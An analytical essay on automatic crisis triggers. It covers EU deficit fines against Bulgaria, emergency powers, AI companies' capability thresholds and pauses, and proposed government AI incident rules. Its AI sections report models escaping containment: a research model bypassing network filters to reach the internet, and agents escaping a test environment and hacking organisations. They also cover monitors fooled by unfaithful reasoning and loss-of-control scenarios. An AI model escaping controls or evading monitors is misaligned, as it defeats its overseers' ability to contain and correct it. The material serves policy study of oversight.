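In 2011, 24 countries were in the procedure, and by the middle of 2019 none were, probably mainly because their economies recovered. The threat of fines might also have helped without any being imposed, but the last of the countries left after 2016, when the threat was least believable.

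The size of the fine may matter more than the default. Under the same 2011 regulation, ministers voted in 2015 to fine Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its deficit. The fine required an ordinary vote in favour. It was small and punished a specific act of misreporting rather than a government's whole economic policy.

The EU has since moved towards smaller fines. Parltrack's *Excessive deficit procedure* records that a 2024 reform set fines of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months. For euro countries that fail to act on a first recommendation, a later amendment cut the fine from 0.2% of GDP to at most 0.02% every six months. The Commission argued that lower amounts would make fines easier to use.

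### Bulgaria's proposed fine

In November 2025 all nine open procedures were on hold (European Commission, 2025). The hold was more orderly than the 2003 suspension because it meant the Commission saw no need for further steps at that stage.

EU ministers opened a deficit procedure against Bulgaria on 10 July 2026, six months after it adopted the euro. On 24 November the Commission asked them to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective action, while the other eight procedures stayed on hold (EUbusiness, *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances*, 2026). Bulgaria faces a fine of up to about €23 million, according to EUalive's *Brussels moves to fine Bulgaria over budget blowout months after euro entry*. Hungary cannot be fined in this way because it does not use the euro. Ministers are due to consider the case on 11 December 2026. If they agree,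 Bulgaria will be the first country fined for its deficit, though the fine may come later.

Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, gave much the same explanation as the Commission for why earlier offenders had escaped fines. The old fines were so large, he said, that "it has never come to actual fining" (The Sofia Globe, *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit*, 2026). He called the new fine "symbolic" in financial terms, but complained that other countries that were failing to reduce their deficits had not been fined.

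He has a point about unequal results. The Commission expects Bulgaria's deficit to be 5% of GDP in 2026. It forecasts deficits of 5.7% for both France and Belgium in 2028 if their policies stay the same, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026). But the reformed rules judge countries mainly by how fast their spending grows. Bulgaria's spending is set to grow by 10.7% in 2026, against a ceiling of 4.2%. Belgium's spending growth is within its ceiling for 2026, and its planned excess in 2027 falls under an exemption for military spending.

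Governments and the Commission therefore now settle much of the outcome before anyone mentions a fine, by setting each country's ceiling and deciding which spending to exempt. Bulgaria's overshoot was too large for any exemption to cover. Bulgaria is also a small country with a new government, and its case alone does not show whether the Commission would propose even a tiny fine for France.

Requiring a vote to stop a response, rather than to start one, can overcome voters' reluctance, but only if someone else reliably starts the process. In the EU, the Commission could decline to start it. A measured threshold that started the process automatically would close that gap, but governments would then have more reason to argue over the threshold and the exemptions.

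### The democratic objection

The main objection to automatic powers is that they take decisions away from people whom voters can remove. A trigger written years earlier may not suit the crisis that occurs. If it does harm, officials can say they only followed the rule, and the people who wrote it may have left office. Whoever measures the indicator also gains power that nobody voted to give them. The objection is especially strong for national budgets, because control of taxes and spending is one of a parliament's oldest powers. A reverse vote lets an unelected Commission and a minority of ministers fine an elected government.

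A rule that activates a crisis response automatically has some democratic legitimacy because elected politicians agreed to it in advance, when they could consider it calmly. That legitimacy is weaker twenty years later, when voters may want something else. Leaving the decision to governments isn't always democratic either. In 2015, EU governments avoided activating temporary protection, and they held no vote on it that citizens could examine.

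Expiry dates force elected politicians to reconsider a measure, though they often renew it. Temporary protection lasts for one year and then continues automatically for up to another year unless ministers end it. After that, they may extend it "by up to one year". Governments have repeated this last step, although the wording, read literally, seems to allow only three years in total. In July 2026 their ambassadors approved an extension for Ukrainians until March 2028, six years after activation, but excluded men of military age, according to CNA's *EU extends right to stay for Ukrainians, excludes military-age men* (2026). The extensions are easy to defend because the war has not ended, but the deadlines have still made governments reconsider who should have protection.

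Legislators can also review an emergency measure soon after it starts. Canada's Emergencies Act lets the cabinet declare an emergency at once, but the cabinet must ask Parliament within seven sitting days to confirm the declaration. In February 2022 the government used the Act against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration a week later, and the government withdrew it two days after that. A federal court found the declaration unreasonable in January 2024, too late to affect the emergency, so its ruling could only guide future governments.

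Review also requires information. In April 2026 a European Parliament committee, in *Alignment with the EU economic governance framework and further simplification*, supported the changes to the deficit rules but wanted Parliament to receive the Commission's information at the same time as ministers. This would make it easier to see why the Commission had or hadn't proposed a sanction, without slowing sanctions down.

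The most useful safeguard is probably to make only a narrow first step automatic and leave the rest to a vote. In 2015, for example, crossing a threshold could have started the registration of Syrians and a count of available housing, while ministers kept the decision on residence rights. A mistaken first step would then have done little harm. But the first step may be too small to matter. Bulgaria's maximum fine was less than a hundredth of the amount by which its spending exceeded its ceiling, which was 2.3% of GDP, though Radev admitted that the damage to the country's reputation was real.

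## AI companies' capability thresholds

Several AI companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards once their models become dangerous enough. Such an *if-then commitment* has four parts: a dangerous capability, a test for it, a threshold, and a safeguard that the company must have in place once the model reaches the threshold. For example, the capability might be helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The test might compare how far such people get in a laboratory with and without the model, and the threshold is the point at which the model's help counts as significant. The safeguard might be software that blocks dangerous answers, along with better protection against theft of the model.

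A company can test a model before releasing it, so a *capability threshold* can in principle prompt action before anyone is hurt, unlike the death counts used in the World Bank's pandemic insurance. But nobody can directly observe whether a model would help a terrorist, so companies measure something easier and use judgement to infer the risk. The company also writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and pays for the safeguard, whereas a government facing a fine under the EU's deficit procedure is at least not the only judge of its own case.

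### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined in some detail the second level, for the models of the time, and the third, for more capable ones. It left the fourth and later levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

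Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company would therefore have to pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time. A footnote weakened this promise. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. From the second version, of October 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

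Other revisions replaced fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic (2026) lists small lapses in the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The company then doubled the interval between tests to six months. It also stopped using tests specified in advance and required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to design the tests for each new level before its models reached it. Each change had a sensible reason, usually that the science of testing was moving too fast for fixed rules, but together they turned a nearly automatic trigger into guided discretion.

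Anthropic activated the third level in May 2025 without knowing whether its models had passed the threshold for biological weapons. This was a good decision by the cost-loss rule, since the possible harm was enormous and the company could afford the safeguards. These included classifiers, which are programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees mattered much less. That may be right, but people have reason to be suspicious when a company narrows a requirement in the month it takes effect.

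### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. If a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold and the promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy.

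In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

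Governments had also moved slowly, and the emphasis in Washington had shifted to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had managed the third level alone at a reasonable cost, but it thought later levels might be impossible without help. It cited the research institute RAND, which considers its highest standard for protecting models from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated their purpose.

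Ambiguity is a better argument against relying on the thresholds than against the promise. In May 2025 Anthropic dealt with the same ambiguity by acting as if its models had crossed the threshold. It could do so because the safeguards were affordable, whereas it could lose its place in the industry during a pause of unknown length. A company facing such a pause has a strong reason to conclude that its model falls just short of the threshold. Williams and Freund report this perverse incentive as one of the justifications for the change.

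### Competition as a reason not to act first

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), mainly emphasizes competition. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful one pauses while others continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace. The careful company also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

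A simple example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose two companies are level, and each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. The chance of one is 10% if both continue, 2% if both pause to build safeguards, and 8% if only one pauses. A company that continues alone also takes business worth 5 from the other. The expected losses to a company are:

| | Other company pauses | Other company continues |
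|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2 | 13 |
| It continues | 3 | 10 |

Each company does best by copying the other. Both would rather pause together than race, but neither should pause alone, so it could work for each to promise to pause if the other does. If the business at stake were worth 7 instead of 5, continuing alone would mean a loss of only 1. Each company would then continue regardless of what the other did, and only an outside rule could stop them.

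The argument also rests on the assumption that a pause by one company hardly reduces the danger. If pausing alone cut the chance of catastrophe to 4%, the company's loss would be 9 (4 from the remaining risk plus 5 in lost business), which is better than the 10 from racing. A company whose own models cause much of the risk therefore has a weaker excuse for waiting for others to pause. This may apply to Anthropic, which is one of the leading developers.

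### What replaced the promise

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still plans to maintain the third-level safeguards. For more dangerous capabilities, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems will not cause a catastrophe, but says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

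It does promise some steps that depend on its competitors. Here a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
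| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match their overall level of safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises do not cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so.

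The policy also relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information from its public version.

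Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company describes as non-binding. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Goals like this produce useful work, but missing one would not stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

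### A broken promise or an honest one

Critics say that Anthropic withdrew its commitment just as it began to matter. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The timing supports the critics, since Anthropic had admitted only two weeks earlier that it could barely rule out that a model had reached a threshold. The commitment was time-inconsistent, like a supervisor's promise to be strict with banks, because keeping it became burdensome only once a threshold was near.

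Williams and Freund were also worried at first. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have damaged its reputation. An actual pause would have shown the public that the company took the danger seriously, and publishing a report of high risk is unlikely to do that. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They add that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if competition is the real problem.

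They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. Using the clause would have tempted the company to play down the risk its models added. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a promise a company can't keep misleads anyone who relies on it, including a government that delays regulation because of it.

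Their reply is a better defense of being honest about the old promise than of the weakness of the new ones. Anthropic could have kept a narrower commitment, such as a 30-day pause after any threshold is met while outsiders examined the evidence. Williams and Freund themselves suggest minimum spending on safety goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

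OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

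Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, and early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. It had already said in February 2025 that its use of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI reserved a similar freedom that April. Anthropic was therefore unusual mainly in how firmly people believed its promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, describes commitments to halt development if a model gains a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready.

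### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or begun | Announced on 18 August | Began on 20 September |
| Cause | A security incident in July and signs that a new model might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks | A research model's escape to the internet |
| Work stopped | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models |
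| End | After two weeks, though the largest planned run stayed on hold | On 1 October, after OpenAI had closed the security gap |

The July incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes it as an attack that compromised accounts on four services. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, and let them resume one by one under stricter rules. On 7 August it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and this finding as reasons for slowing down. The August pause is the closest any of these cases comes to a capability threshold working as intended, and OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence.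 But OpenAI had already stopped some of the work because of the July incident, so the threshold's effect is unclear.

It is also unclear who made either decision, since neither OpenAI's August announcement nor TechSpot's account of the September pause names anyone. The Preparedness Framework leaves the choice to the company's leaders, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group asked for a pause or the executives decided on one themselves.

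After the first pause, OpenAI changed its staff's default from continuing a run to stopping it. Its monitoring system was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the on-call teams could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to stop the run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring required extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the indicator has a weakness because the monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down, which does not always reflect its real aims.

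The rule failed a test a month later. On 20 September a research model that was not allowed to use the internet found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The alert came within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and nobody stopped the run by hand until two and a half hours later. The signal and the warning both worked, but the people who received the warning seem to have relied on the automatic shutdown.

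The second pause was broader than the first. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This condition has no measurable threshold, so only the company could judge when it was met. OpenAI also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved. During the pause, it delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but, according to the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar".

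OpenAI has since changed how it starts and stops work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises them: a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. A central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The output also stops automatically if that system becomes unavailable, which deals directly with September's failure.

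These pauses weaken the claim that no company can afford to act first. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the first pause. But its position was unusually comfortable. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pauses of about two weeks also provide little evidence about whether a company could survive a six-month pause.

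OpenAI's rivals did not join its pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented misbehaviour that might require such a pause. By late September, according to TechSpot, Anthropic had admitted that its agents had also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint pause with competitors, but agreement looked difficult. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported a slowdown, which had already helped to prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

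### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is now a doubling of the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the speedup and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the resources effectively going into models normally grow ninefold in a year, they would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) to reach the threshold. A model that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost would also count. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

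In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 means 76-fold growth and a factor of two means 81-fold, a difference that no existing measurement could reliably detect. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

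On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, in a document for investors before its stock-market flotation. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements lag behind the research, just as it was sensible for floods in Bangladesh. But Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts secret, so outsiders can't check them the way they can check a river forecast against the river.

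Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy calls for comprehensive records of AI development, better security research and closer checks on its models' behaviour. None of its promises to delay seems to apply, because OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to claim a clear lead, and the escapes at OpenAI make it hard to argue that every competitor has contained the risk.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The decision was discretionary. The threshold concerns research inside the company, which holding back releases does not by itself slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still calls a halt to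 AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes legal speed limits on using AI to build better AI, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

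## Proposed government triggers for AI emergencies

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026, they could hold back only their own models. A government can bind every developer in its territory, but few governments have decided what would make them do so. Most AI rules now in force require companies to report harm that has already happened. Researchers, think tanks, members of Congress and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed ways to start a response sooner, but most of their proposals don't fully specify the trigger.

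### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, both require developers to report certain incidents.

| | EU AI Act: "serious incident" | SB 53: "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | An AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
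| Deadline | For high-risk systems, usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure; for the most capable general-purpose models, "without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | California's Office of Emergency Services |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

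Reporting an incident does not contain it. SB 53 requires Californian officials to publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year, but gives them no power to withdraw a model. The EU's rules go further by requiring national authorities to take "appropriate measures" within seven days of a report on a high-risk system, and by allowing the European Commission to order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Under both EU provisions, officials choose which measure to take. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues more generally that governments and researchers put most of their effort into preventing AI incidents and comparatively little into responding to them.

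Few countries have an emergency plan for AI. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level, and adds that Chinese guidelines define severity levels and a four-phase response. Australia has no AI crisis plan, although its government says it is preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and is studying how AI harms fit into its general crisis framework.

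A general emergency plan may be adequate for the effects of an AI incident, since hospitals need generators in a blackout whether a storm or an AI model caused it. It is less likely to specify who can order a developer to shut down a model or hand over records.

### An escalation framework

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether rules like these would catch the incidents they are meant for. They began by designing a framework of their own for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. From 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, they kept eight. An assessor goes through them in order:

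1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor? If it was not, the assessor discards the incident.
2. Does existing law exclude this kind of incident, as it often does for military uses? If so, the assessor discards it.
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet come to harm.
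4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and has that harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

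The assessor can escalate an incident, issue an alert, or discard it. Escalation means that countries need to coordinate a response, and it follows from step 3 or from severe harm that also needs containing across borders. An alert means that countries should share information or offer help, and it applies to less severe incidents that either matter across borders or were revealing near misses. The assessor discards all other incidents.

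The framework applies whether or not anyone intended the harm, since assessors rarely know this at first. WHO's rules likewise cover both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* cites the full preprint under another title, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*.

### The test on ten incidents

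Gomez and colleagues then put ten incidents through the framework. Five escalated, two raised an alert and three were discards.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
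| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with generative AI | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites seeded chatbots' training data with Russian disinformation | Escalate |
| Researchers opened an exposed database of the AI-agent platform Moltbook in under three minutes, and found 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
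| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli army reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, but even these required some interpretation. For example, the espionage campaign was escalated at step 3, although it does not obviously fit any of the three dangers listed in that step.

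The Grok images and the psychological harm were harder to assess. Gomez and colleagues write that both escalated on severity once step 4 had grouped the individual cases. They also report that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for adding categories together. The assessors therefore seem to have escalated both by judgement, since neither met the written threshold.

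The test also cannot show how many false alarms the framework would cause. Gomez and colleagues chose incidents to cover the main areas of risk and did not sample the everyday malfunctions that would make up most reports to a working system. They had no independent standard for which incidents should be escalated. They acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might have judged some incidents differently.

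### Stolen model weights

The main finding of Gomez and colleagues concerns triggers that take effect only after harm is confirmed. Suppose a developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon. Such a trigger would not take effect, because nobody has been harmed, even though it is unknown who has the copy.

SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft, because the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury (or property damage, in the version that Gomez and colleagues quote). The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only incidents that already meet the definition. If the thief uses the model in an attack in September, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer learns of the attack.

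The EU's Act gives much the same result because the theft has not yet led to any of the listed harms, though a lawyer could argue that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property. However, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days. This closes most of the gap, but only for the companies that sign.

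The framework is supposed to escalate the theft at step 3, but a strict assessor might reject the case at step 1, which requires that AI was a cause. A human thief with a stolen password needs no AI. The school-shooting case failed at step 1 because OpenAI's system might have detected the danger but did not cause it. Putting step 3 first would fix the problem.

Gomez and colleagues propose escalating before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The theft of a model's weights meets the first and third conditions. Whether harm is likely depends on the thief, but this uncertainty matters less when deciding whether to report the theft than when deciding whether to mount a costly response. Warning other developers and health authorities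 costs little, so by the cost-loss rule even a small chance of an attack justifies it. WHO's rules similarly require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

SB 53 has one trigger that requires no injury, the clause on models that deceive their developers. OpenAI's research model that reached the internet in September 2026 might have met it, depending on whether using a gap in a filter counts as deception and whether the episode showed a "materially" higher risk.

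### Single incidents and untestable thresholds

Existing rules also treat each incident separately. A single fake image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, and SB 53 counts casualties and damage from "a single incident", so a million such images are still treated as separate minor incidents. The EU avoids this problem in finance by requiring firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea for step 4, but it is harder to apply to AI because related incidents may involve several companies that do not share data.

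Some legal thresholds are also hard to test. Before an engineer can report an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", somebody has to list those obligations, decide what would breach each of them and find signs of a breach in the company's data. Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident occurs. By contrast, SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear but very high. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both.

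The EU's financial rules are again a possible compromise, with lower thresholds on several measures, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. But AI developers can't count the people a chatbot has manipulated as easily as financial firms can count clients and hours.

### Standing conditions

The fourth finding concerns harms with no clear beginning or end, which Gomez and colleagues call *standing conditions*. Their main example is psychological harm from talking to chatbots. OpenAI's figure of 500,000 users a week is about 0.07% of the total. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe potential for "disempowerment" (roughly, distorting what users believe, value or do) in fewer than one in 1,000, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

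A trigger designed for events does not work for a harm that occurs in many countries every day, because its cross-border criteria are always met. If the trigger counts the harm, the alarm never stops, and if it excludes the harm, the trigger misses it entirely. The 2016 pandemic playbook had the same difficulty with dengue.

Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the indicator would be an abnormal change in how common, how severe or how widespread a harm is. They would introduce it in three steps:

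1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but are not the same, so nobody can compare or combine the figures.
2. Developers measure these harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies.
3. Regulators set the tolerances and decide what counts as reportable, such as a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a fixed level.

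The order matters, because if regulators skip the first two steps, each company will in effect set its own baseline.

Watching for change makes sense because the level alone is weak evidence about AI's effect. Some of the 500,000 people would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT, as some people in any large population do. A sharp rise in the share after the release of a new model would be much better evidence against the model. But the measured share can also rise because a company has improved its detection, just as wider testing raises the number of confirmed cases in an epidemic.

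Under a change-based trigger, today's level of harm also counts as normal, and a slow rise can be missed because the trigger compares each month only with the one before. Regulators would therefore also need a fixed ceiling. If the share grew by 3% a month from 0.07%, it would pass a ceiling of 0.1% after 13 months.

### Emergency powers and shared plans

The framework ends by recommending that countries coordinate, but does not say who should do what. Other proposals start with how governments should respond. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could lead to lasting international rules if governments prepare for it. Among other measures, it recommends that each country have emergency powers that activate automatically under "specific, pre-defined 'trigger' conditions". Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily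 restrict the operation of AI systems, and open channels to other governments.

The paper does not specify the conditions. It also attaches all these powers to the same trigger, although a needless shutdown could stop work at thousands of businesses that rely on a model, while a needless data request wastes only some staff time. Data requests could reasonably be automatic at a low threshold, with a named official deciding on restrictions at a higher one.

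Chatham House also proposes shared if-then plans, in which governments, international bodies and companies agree on "red lines" beforehand and a breach activates a prepared protocol. For example, if evidence emerged that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon, countries would report the threat to each other, and companies might have to shut down a model or issue a patch. Some bodies could prepare without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes.

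The paper cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration, as its precedent. An American draft had been ready years before governments were willing to agree, and it sped up the final agreement. This is good evidence that a draft saves time once governments are willing to act, but not that it makes them willing. Chatham House concedes that the use of even a binding commitment would depend on politics at the time. The Swiss authorities had a detailed resolution plan for Credit Suisse but chose something else.

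The most specialised proposal is RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which considers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It finds "no clear thresholds" for when such an incident should start an emergency response, and no consensus on which abilities or warning signs matter most. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on detection criteria, that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

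These are mostly steps towards a trigger, and reasonable ones, since officials cannot set a threshold for something they have not defined. Speed is the difficulty, because containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, as Somani and colleagues warn. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop its runaway model in September, while SB 53 allows 15 days for a report. The developer therefore has to respond first to a loss of control. A government trigger is more useful for what follows, such as warning other countries or taking over when the developer fails. The United States and China have taken steps towards an incident hotline, according to Amodei, which would help with the warnings.

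### Bills to block dangerous models

In the United States, several drafts would let the government stop an AI model before it does harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that combines this power with a duty of care for AI companies and would override state AI laws. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House in July.

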